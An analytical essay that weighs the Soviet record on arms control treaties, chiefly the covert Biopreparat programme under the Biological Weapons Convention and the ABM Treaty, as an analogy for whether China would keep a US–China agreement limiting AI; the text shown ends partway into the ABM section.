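# Soviet arms control behavior as an analogy for Chinese intentions on AI

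## What the two sides take from the Soviet record

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union signed many arms control agreements with the United States and other countries, and it kept some and broke others. People now cite that record in arguments about China and artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China lead the world in AI. Many researchers fear that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and some of them want the two countries to agree on limits. Nobody knows whether Beijing would keep such an agreement, because the two countries have never made one. Both sides of the argument therefore look to the nearest precedent, a Communist great power that bargained with Washington over dangerous technology.

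The question became practical in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further understanding that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

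China hawks expect Beijing to use AI talks or treaties for advantage and to cheat on any limits, so they want the United States to keep its lead. Cooperation advocates think the two countries can reach useful AI agreements even though neither trusts the other. Both camps cite the Soviet Union, but they mostly cite different treaties.

### What an arms control agreement consists of

Arms control agreements between rivals restrict the number, type, location or testing of weapons. Three matter most here. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, bans biological weapons. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against ballistic missiles. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated the two countries' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range.

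A party complies when it does what the agreement requires, whatever its motive. Verification is how the other parties find out whether it does. A state can watch from outside with its own satellites, radars and sensors (national technical means) or send inspectors into the other party's facilities (on-site inspection). Neither method catches every violation, and by the 1980s American officials asked only whether the system would reveal a violation large enough to matter, early enough for the United States to respond. If it would not, the other party has a chance of breakout, which means leaving or breaking the agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before anyone reacts. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no verification system, and much of the disagreement over what it means for AI is about that absence.

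Some agreements, called confidence-building measures, restrict no weapons and only make it less likely that one side misreads the other. Examples are a hotline and a rule that each side must announce its missile tests. A hawk can support such measures and still reject a treaty that limits weapons. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) puts the September arrangements in this class, since they restrain neither country's AI work and include no verification or enforcement.

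### The treaty that Moscow broke

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* takes that position. The free-market Washington think tank published the essay, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", in May 2026, a week before the Beijing summit. It endorses dialogue, crisis channels and voluntary norms, and praises the Cold War hotline, but it opposes binding limits, citing two precedents. The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship tonnage of five powers. Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934 and built without restriction, while the other navies had fleets shaped by years of planning around limits Japan no longer observed. The second is the BWC. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programs in history, so the countries that complied never saw the defection coming.

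R Street concludes from these cases that formal limits reward the cheater wherever compliance is hard to verify and defection has little downside. It argues that this applies to AI because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and because an outsider could not tell a compliant research program from one that violated a treaty.

The naval case fits the rule badly. Foreign governments could count battleships, and Japan withdrew openly. Breakout hurt the others, and better inspectors would not have prevented it. The BWC fits much better, but the Soviet example is hardly needed to support the rule. R Street itself mentions that South Africa and Iraq cheated on the same convention, and those governments shared little with Moscow beyond a promise that nobody could check. If governments cheat because a promise can't be checked, Washington should be tempted too, and a treaty with working verification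 would remove much of the temptation. The argument then depends mostly on whether anyone can verify limits on AI, and very little on Chinese character.

A harsher version comes from Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favors AI arms control "because Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American institutions would more or less make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that no one in China did. They find the same asymmetry in Soviet nuclear arms control, where in their view Moscow had "an extremely poor track record of compliance", and in Germany's handling of the Versailles Treaty after the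 First World War. They also argue that China trails in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. According to a note at the end of the essay, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section on the state of play in AI, but the argument about China and the Soviet Union lies outside that section.

Dodge and Hochberg infer Beijing's intention from the kind of state China is, which makes their claim broad but also easier to challenge. If the absence of the rule of law produces cheating, Moscow should have cheated on nearly every treaty, so each one it kept is evidence against their claim. R Street's rule predicts cheating only where it is hard to detect, so a missile treaty that Moscow kept doesn't contradict it. The Versailles example also suggests that detecting violations is not enough to enforce a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg say the other parties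 knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to act on them.

Hawks can also make their case without the Soviet Union. Fox News' *Are Trump and Xi making a genuine breakthrough* (2026), an opinion piece published after the Beijing summit, counts four promises on fentanyl that Xi made to American presidents between 2016 and 2025 and says he broke all of them. Evidence about China should count for more than evidence about another country, if it is relevant. The fentanyl promises may not be, since they were about policing private exporters, while a weapons treaty restrains the state's own forces. But an AI agreement would probably require Beijing to police private companies too.

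### The treaties that enemies managed to sign

On the other side, the statement with the most eminent signatories is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning AI uses and behaviors that no country would permit.

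The signed text does not mention the Cold War, but a list of questions and answers on the same page does. The organizers caution that the list may not reflect every signatory's views. It cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the BWC, both concluded by governments during the Cold War, as proof that rivals can cooperate "despite mutual distrust and hostility" and that international red lines are therefore possible.

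A reader objected to that sentence almost at once. In a comment on *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates* (2025), the organizers' announcement on the web forum LessWrong, the reader advised them to drop the BWC as a positive example. The reader quoted a blog post according to which the convention contained no verification measures and Moscow massively expanded its secret program right after signing. The reader added that Wikipedia discussed Soviet non-compliance but did not directly confirm all of the post's claims. The organizers replied that they knew about this problem and had mentioned enforcement and verification in their text because of it. They thought it would already help a great deal if a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, could inspect AI companies, and they offered to see whether they could add a caveat.

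At the end of July 2026, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* page still had the sentence about the BWC, with no caveat about Soviet cheating. The organizers had by then added a better example, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, over 72,000 metric tonnes. That total does not include any stockpile that a government hides.

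The reply explains well what the organizers want, but it concedes the example to the hawks. Two enemies did negotiate and ratify the BWC. Hawks accept that enemies can sign a treaty but deny that it would hold, and the BWC is their best evidence. The convention also still lacks a way to verify compliance. Segerie, CeSIA's director and a lead organizer of the call, has drawn attention to a speech at the UN General Assembly in which Trump promised to enforce the BWC with a trustworthy verification system based on AI.

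Other advocates of cooperation cite Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev instead. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, citing as precedent the nuclear arms agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s. He presumably means the INF Treaty, which is a stronger precedent than the BWC because each country let the other's inspectors onto its territory, but Sanders does not mention the inspections.

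The Cipher Brief's *Part II*, a May 2026 essay on the Beijing summit, cites the 1986 Reykjavík meeting, where Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons but left without a deal. The essay emphasizes Gorbachev's lasting regret. That regret may be a reason for Trump and Xi to try for a deal, but it has no bearing on what either would do after signing one.

### Wanting restraint and keeping to it

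Participants in this debate often conflate two questions: whether the Chinese government actually wants the restraint on catastrophic AI risk that it talks about, and whether it would comply with an agreement.

The Common Dreams news report *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*, from September 2026, shows how easily questions of compliance, sincerity and willingness to sign are confused. In it, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says the "toughest aspect of our situation" is what to do if China would not honor a slowdown, which is a worry about compliance. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman says that all parties should work together on AI and condemns "fearmongering", and whether readers believe him depends on how sincere they think Beijing is. A scholar in Singapore calls a deal "next to impossible" because AI belongs to each state's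 core security interests, which is a doubt about whether the two countries would sign at all. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause tries to separate these objections by asking whether the opponent thinks China would refuse an agreement or would sign one and not stick to it, but the opponent never answers.

A government's compliance with a treaty does not always reflect whether it supports the treaty's purpose. It may comply with a treaty whose purpose it cares nothing about because inspectors would catch any cheating and the penalty would exceed the gain. A government that would prefer mutual restraint may cheat because it believes the other side already is. The blog post in the LessWrong exchange attributes something like this to the Soviet Union. Years later, some former Soviet biologists told researchers that intelligence officers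 had indicated that the Americans were probably running a program too, since they would not otherwise have signed a treaty without verification. This account is third-hand and self-serving, but it may be true. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagines the same outcome for AI, with both governments writing loopholes into an agreement, secretly using them, and concluding that the other must be doing the same.

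The evidence of Chinese sincerity consists mostly of statements. In its account of the September summit, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", as War on the Rocks records. After Shenzhen, the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had repeated the point, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This consistency is some evidence of sincerity, but a government that planned to cheat would say the same.

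Both camps cite the fact that China is behind the United States in AI, but this doesn't settle what China intends any more than its words do. Dodge and Hochberg take it as proof that Beijing wants limits only to hold back the United States. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue takes it as a reason to expect Beijing to agree to limits, since the side that is losing a race has more to gain from stopping it. Both may be right, because China could propose limits out of self-interest and still intend to keep them.

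How much this matters depends on verification. Washington could sign an agreement with a government it believed to be wholly insincere if each side could reliably detect violations in time to respond. Without any ability to detect them, Washington would have to rely almost entirely on the other government's sincerity, which is harder to observe than a violation.

### The analogy in two steps

The Soviet analogy starts from a fact about how Moscow treated an agreement, then extends it from the Soviet Union to China and from weapons to AI.

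The first step requires identifying what caused the Soviet behavior and showing that the same cause is at work in Beijing. One-party rule alone cannot explain why Soviet behavior varied, because the Soviet Union was a one-party state both when it broke the BWC and when it admitted American inspectors under the INF Treaty. More likely causes are how easily Moscow could hide a violation, what it stood to gain, and what it believed the Americans were doing.

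The second step requires AI to resemble the weapon in question in the ways that made cheating easy or hard. Biology has both civilian and military uses, and a germ-weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory. Missiles are large, and satellites can often find their launchers. R Street in effect treats AI as similar to biological weapons. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue treats it as closer to missiles, and claims that Chinese and American monitors could watch each other's data centers less intrusively than inspectors have watched nuclear sites. Much of the apparent disagreement about China's honesty is actually about whether a monitor would notice a forbidden training run. Anyone who cites the BWC or the INF Treaty as the definitive Soviet precedent is already assuming an answer to that question.

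The hawks rely on different steps in the argument, so what could change their minds also differs. Dodge and Hochberg rely mainly on the first step, although they also think AI verification would fail. A good Chinese record on past treaties would damage their case but barely affect R Street's, while proof that outsiders can monitor the computing power behind advanced AI would do the opposite.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised anyone tempted by an analogy to list the similarities and differences between then and now before drawing a lesson. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong found that the American officials who decided to escalate in Vietnam in 1965 used Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu to judge what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake and which policies would work. They tended to pick these precedents for surface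 resemblance, and they held on to them when critics pointed out the differences. In the AI debate, the surface resemblance is a Communist rival with a dangerous technology, and it would be the same whichever Soviet treaty one had in mind.

ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, written when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, argues that few of the AI commentators who cite US-Soviet negotiations seem to have read much of the history. It says they reduce that history to a stable balance of terror after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even though technology, budgets and strategy kept changing on both sides. Soviet positions changed too. In 1967 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, urged Premier Alexei Kosygin to forgo a race in missile defenses, and Kosygin answered angrily that defense was moral and aggression immoral. Five years later Moscow signed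 the ABM Treaty, which an American who took Kosygin's answer as the settled Soviet view would not have predicted.

Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that "defection has happened before" and "collaboration has happened before" no longer persuade anyone who started from the opposite view. The commenter proposed asking instead under what conditions each happens and which of those conditions hold now. For the Soviet Union, those questions have partial answers, because the treaties ran for years and some of the people who kept or broke them later talked about it.

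## Biopreparat and the Biological Weapons Convention

Few people outside Russia now dispute that Moscow approved a much larger germ-weapons program shortly before it signed the BWC, and then ran the program in secret for about twenty years. Historians still disagree about why. The disagreement matters because some of the possible reasons were peculiar to the Soviet Union, while others would appeal to almost any government.

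### A ban without inspectors

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American germ-weapons program without waiting for Moscow to do the same. The United States has had no offensive program since, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban, recalled in PBS's *Plague War* that one of the main arguments in the papers Nixon received was that the country already had a nuclear deterrent. He didn't claim to know Nixon's motives, but he rejected the popular idea that the United States gave up the weapons because they were ineffective.

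Britain closed its biological weapons program in 1956 and proposed a treaty banning such weapons in 1968. According to *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty but nobody is checking* (Samore, 2021), Britain originally wanted each country to declare the facilities it could use for germ weapons and an international agency to inspect them. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, then changed its mind and submitted its own draft in Geneva on March 30, 1971. In a memorandum the State Department later published, the American official Guhin called the draft a substantial shift toward the American position.

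Moscow would support a treaty only if its verification provisions were removed. Washington and London agreed, Samore writes, because they considered Soviet participation essential. Leitenberg (2014) told a US House committee in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the final American-Soviet text also dropped a British-proposed ban on research. Nixon approved "moving ahead promptly", in the words of Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. That December the UN General Assembly commended the convention by 110 votes to none, as Rogers reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*. The signing ceremony took place on April 10, 1972.

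Washington had already decided to destroy the weapons it was promising to give up, so even a Soviet promise it could not verify seemed like a gain, though accepting one looks careless in hindsight. The convention gave the United States no way to find out whether Moscow had destroyed its own weapons. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

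### The decision to expand

Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet side comes from Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists over roughly a decade for a history they published in 2012. Russia keeps the official archives closed. The scientists mostly came from the civilian part of the program and were not cleared to know about decisions at the top, so any account of the leadership's thinking is partly a reconstruction.

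The program dated from 1928. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) describes a faction in the Defense Ministry that, by the late 1960s, thought the program was solving no military problems and that growing nuclear forces made it unnecessary. He credits two men with reviving it: Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the program and believed in it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically ambitious biochemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers.

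Soviet biology was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had both backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics. Ovchinnikov needed money to catch up, and he seems to have concluded that the army would provide it. Friends in the Academy of Sciences told Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected, that Ovchinnikov had sent the Central Committee a memorandum on the military need for biotechnology, modeled on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Ovchinnikov supposedly also said that the Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas leaves open whether that quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the program's most influential advocate.

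Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, while Zilinskas places the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971. Both dates are before the convention was signed, so the blog post quoted on LessWrong, which put the expansion right after the signing, was slightly too favorable to Moscow. The Soviet government approved the program that would violate the treaty in the same period that it was helping to write it.

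A secret decree in 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff. The Soviet Union's large civilian biotechnology industry, which made medicines and food supplements, gave Biopreparat a plausible cover. A 1974 decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, so there was real civilian science to conceal the secret work.

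Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the Soviet biological weapons program, though people often use its name for the whole. The other three belonged to the ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across all four, plus a large military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Staff numbers are less certain. A reviewer of the 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quoted on Abbey's page for the book, gives a figure of as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, but doesn't make clear whether this is a peak or a running total. The older estimate in the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* is 25,000 to 32,000. Even the lower figure is unusually large, since Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, found that most national programs since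 1900 had fewer than 100 people.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological facility called Compound 19. The outside world heard nothing until October, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the American documents that followed. After fuller reports appeared in early 1980, analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring and found signs of an accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

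Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten tainted meat. The story had some support, since anthrax occurred naturally in the region and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Meselson to examine its evidence, and he was skeptical. Much of it was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson also had some reason to distrust Washington, which was accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that he and other investigators found unsubstantiated. In 1988 he called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and a year later he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

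Meselson's own investigation later proved him wrong. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian government let him bring a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and again in 1993. The team examined autopsy material, interviewed people in the city and worked out where the victims had been. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. This pattern showed that the anthrax had come through the air from the facility.

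One dispute remained, over the size of the release. Meselson estimated that it was very small, which left open the possibility that the compound was doing defensive research, which the convention allows. American specialists thought the release must have been far larger, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

American intelligence knew of a deadly accident and had satellite images, and its suspicion was correct, but for more than a decade it could not convince a leading independent expert. He changed his mind after he got access to the site.

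### What the West missed, and what it did after finding out

Throughout the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused Moscow of violating the convention, citing Sverdlovsk as a main piece of evidence, but it badly underestimated the program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describe American intelligence on the subject as meager and often dubious in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. The program was hard to assess because satellite photographs of a laboratory don't show the purpose of the work inside, and a Defense Intelligence Agency document describes peaceful and military research on disease as virtually indistinguishable.

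The program's scale became known only when Pasechnik, who directed one of its leading institutes, defected to Britain in late October 1989 (Zilinskas gives March). According to the Federation of American Scientists, he described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council, whom Cross and Carus cite without naming, called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

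The British and American governments then kept fairly quiet about the program. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reconstructs the sequence from Kremlin papers that a Central Committee staff member had collected. George H. W. Bush did not raise the program with Mikhail Gorbachev when they met at Malta in December 1989. On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow jointly protested in private. Leitenberg puts this in mid-March, but a Soviet deputy foreign minister's notes of the meeting support the later date. By July 1991 Western leaders and officials had pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times, without success. They had German reunification to settle and presumably did not want to humiliate a weakening Gorbachev.

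The pressure led to visits by British and American experts, who toured parts of the complex in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted the violation to Bush in February 1992 and then publicly. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about it. Alibek defected the same year and supplied much more detail. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, under which Moscow promised access to its military biological facilities. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to carry this out, which ended in 1996 with no agreement. Western governments gained access to the former Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites, where they were paying for conversion to civilian work, but the three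 main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

By then Russia had also withdrawn the confession. According to Zilinskas, its official position since Vladimir Putin took power has been that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. The US government stated in April 2025 that Russia has an offensive program.

Knowing about a violation doesn't end it, as Dodge and Hochberg argue from the example of Versailles. Britain and the United States had an excellent witness from late 1989 and, from 1992, a confession, but they never got into the laboratories that mattered most.

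### Who in Moscow knew

Zilinskas writes that the program had a higher classification than Soviet nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Very few civilian officials had the clearance between 1969 and 1971, and probably only a few people even in the General Staff knew that an expansion was under discussion. The Soviet diplomats who negotiated the convention may well have known nothing about the program. An American negotiator could therefore have correctly judged them sincere and still have been completely wrong about Soviet intentions.

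By 1990 the foreign ministry knew about the biological weapons program, but it failed to win support for partial disclosure. On January 5 it sent 15 people a draft resolution suggesting that Moscow tell the West it was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident and exchange some information with the Americans. Five days later Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said about never having had such weapons. The next day Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov withdrew the language, calling it unfortunate and ambiguous. Two Central Committee staff members complained that he had "no right to disclose" the information at all.

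In May 1990, during a car trip, US Secretary of State James Baker handed Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze a paper on the Soviet biological weapons program. Shevardnadze replied that he didn't think it could be so but would check. On August 1, he lied to Baker, telling him that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. He used talking points that officials had drafted in the office of Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member for military industry. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze later alluded to an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell, and added that "lying is always unproductive".

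How much Gorbachev knew is harder to settle. Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove with absolute certainty that he knew of the illegal program while denying it to Bush, Baker and Margaret Thatcher. Hoffman is more cautious about the period before May 15, 1990, when Zaikov, at Gorbachev's request, sent him a letter on the program. The letter was highly selective, and Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other, to their president and to the world. Both accounts can be true, because Gorbachev could have known of a violation and denied it without knowing its size.

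Yeltsin promised to abolish the program and signed a decree to do so, but the officials who had run it for decades kept their jobs. Zilinskas thinks the Defense Ministry undermined him, while Leitenberg says he assumed a decree would be enough and then lost interest. On either reading, a leader who had good reason to want compliance and had publicly committed himself to it did not get it from his own military.

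This makes diplomats' statements weak evidence of a state's intentions, whether the diplomats are honest or lying. A diplomat's honesty doesn't show that a weapons directorate is complying, and a diplomat's lie may follow an internal argument that could have gone the other way. "Moscow intended to cheat" is also less precise than it sounds, because Smirnov intended to build weapons, Ovchinnikov apparently wanted laboratories, and the negotiators may have fully intended to honor what they signed.

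### Why Moscow cheated

The military case for the program was thin. In the early 1970s the General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in strategic forces, and the Soviet Union had just fought a border conflict with China. Zilinskas suggests that planners imagined using germ weapons against survivors of a nuclear war, or against Chinese armies too large to stop by other means. When he and Leitenberg asked former Soviet scientists what the weapons were for, a significant proportion said China was the target, but none of them had access to war plans. Cross and Carus point out that there is so little information about any Soviet doctrine for using the weapons that one may doubt it existed. They also find that in other countries, scientific advisers often pushed for a program with only a vague idea of its military use, and the justification came afterwards.

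The institutional explanation fits the Soviet case well. Ovchinnikov wanted funding, Smirnov wanted to protect his directorate, and Leonid Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the Defense Ministry. It explains why a struggling program grew, and why the program continued after the state signed the treaty and after the state itself collapsed. It doesn't explain why nobody stopped the program once the Soviet Union had promised not to have one.

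The low risk of getting caught does explain that. Zilinskas lists the high probability of secrecy among the reasons for the decision, and there would be no inspectors because Moscow had insisted on having none. I would not read too much into that insistence, because Soviet governments of that period disliked foreign inspectors everywhere, including at sites where they had nothing illegal to hide.

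The remaining explanation is that Moscow thought Washington was cheating too, and there is some good evidence for this. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former scientists from secret laboratories, all of whom had attended briefings where KGB officers told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officers also read American military publications that speculated about genetic weapons. In the Soviet press such an article would almost always have signaled official approval, and Zilinskas thinks the officers probably read the American ones the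 same way.

American intelligence may have made this worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to send messages claiming that a secret offensive program continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation a horrendous mistake. They thought it might have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax in particular (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012).

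Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that in his view the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He cited his interviews with former officials and senior scientists, and noted that the Central Committee papers he had seen contain no mention of the operation. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier. The interviews are better evidence. The deception could still have had some influence, since the false messages were sent while Moscow was deciding.

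Many of the scientists and some of the generals probably did believe that the American program continued, but it is less likely that those at the top did. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known the program had ended, and that they habitually exaggerated American capabilities to get money for weapons. Soviet intelligence never found a site where such a program could have been running. A government that truly suspected the United States might also have wanted inspectors in American laboratories, although it would have had to let them into its own. The suspicion seems to have been more an argument used by supporters of the Soviet program than their reason for wanting it.

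### Whether the cheating paid

R Street's claim that formal limits reward the cheater holds only if the cheater gains something. Moscow gained less than the size of its program suggests. Leitenberg says that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, and that there is no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles, despite reports to the contrary. After nearly two decades of advanced research, the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of older, unmodified strains.

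Secrecy also limited what Moscow could do with the weapons, because a weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone or win a concession at a summit. Their value lay in surprise during a major war, which never came. Meanwhile, the program killed Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk and damaged relations with the governments whose help Gorbachev needed.

Moscow never managed to use its violation to its advantage, but the violation did give it a dangerous option. Europe and China were within range of Soviet biological weapons, and Zilinskas judges that NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack. The program also kept at least seven or eight facilities in reserve for large-scale production if a major war seemed near. In such a war, the countries that complied with the convention could have suffered terribly because they didn't know about the program.

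### From Biopreparat to Beijing

Set out in full, the hawks' inference runs roughly as follows:

- Moscow signed the BWC and violated it on a huge scale.
- It did so because of the kind of government it was (Dodge and Hochberg), or because nobody could check (R Street).
- The violation put the countries that complied at a disadvantage.
- Beijing has the same kind of government or would have the same opportunity, and it could hide AI work as easily as Moscow hid germ laboratories.
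- Beijing would therefore sign an AI agreement and cheat, at American expense.

The Soviet violation is beyond serious doubt, but the disadvantage was only potential. The claims about Beijing and about AI need evidence from outside this case. On the cause of the cheating, advocates of cooperation usually reply that the BWC had no verification. Because nobody could check Moscow's promise, the case can't show what Moscow would have done under inspection.

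The reply is mostly right, but hawks have a decent answer to it. The United States signed the same unverifiable treaty and complied. If the lack of inspectors fully explained Soviet cheating, the United States should have cheated too. Dodge and Hochberg would say that American institutions explain the difference, and they may be partly right, since it is hard to imagine an American program of that size staying secret from Congress and the press for twenty years. But compliance was easy for the United States, because Nixon had given up the weapons before the treaty existed, after his government decided it could do without them. The BWC therefore didn't show whether the United States would keep an unverified promise to give up something it badly wanted.

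Hawks can also point out that adding verification is hard. Samore, who coordinated the American position when governments tried in the 1990s, describes the obstacles. Vaccine plants and weapons plants can look alike, a germ program can be small, and the line between defensive and offensive work often depends on intent. Inspectors would have needed to visit many civilian sites, sometimes at short notice. China, Pakistan and Russia opposed nearly all on-site inspections. But the Pentagon also worried about exposing its own defensive work, and the Commerce Department worried about the trade secrets of American drug companies. Germany and Japan raised similar objections to protect their own drug companies.

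The negotiators met 24 times over seven years. In 1998 the Clinton administration proposed a weaker system, with voluntary visits and limited challenge inspections, but that also failed to win agreement. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the proposal, saying it was too weak to detect cheating, and the talks collapsed.

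## The ABM Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

On May 26, 1972, about six weeks after the BWC signing, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow. It limited large structures that satellites could photograph, so it shows how the Soviet Union treated an agreement when the Americans could check compliance. The Soviets violated this treaty too, by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and denied the violation for six years. But they never built the nationwide missile defense that the treaty was meant to prevent.

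### Why the two countries limited defenses

The ABM Treaty limited defenses against ballistic missiles. The reasoning was that each superpower deterred the other by being able to hit back after a surprise attack, and an opponent's missile shield could take that ability away.

A hypothetical example shows how missile defenses could speed up an arms race. Suppose country A has 1,000 warheads and expects a surprise attack by country B to destroy 700 of them. The 300 survivors are enough to ruin B, so B has no reason to attack. Then B builds 250 interceptors, each of which can stop one warhead. They would be of little use against 1,000 warheads, but if B attacked first and faced only 300, just 50 would get through. For 300 to get through again, A needs 550 to survive. Because only 30 percent survive, A must own about 1,830 warheads, 830 more than before. B can't be sure A wants the extra warheads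 only for retaliation, so it now has a reason to add warheads and interceptors of its own.

Real interceptors would often have missed, but A's planners could not count on that. The example also shows that a missile defense helps its owner most if the owner strikes first, which makes any crisis more dangerous.

In the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to build defenses around Moscow, which was one reason the United States developed missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. Within a few years, the Soviet Union had such missiles too.

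### How the Soviet position changed

Kosygin had a Soviet missile defense program to protect when he told McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967 that defense was moral. Podvig (2002) notes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the Soviet Union worked until 1967 on a nationwide missile defense using the same technology as the system around Moscow. Several projects for defending missile bases followed between 1968 and 1970.

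President Lyndon Johnson had held back money for an American missile defense system in the hope of a deal, but after the Glassboro summit he went ahead with a limited one. Moscow agreed to talks in mid-1968, but that August it occupied Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed them. When the talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, both sides proposed strict limits on defenses. The Soviet delegation soon wanted a treaty on defenses alone, but the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles at the same time.

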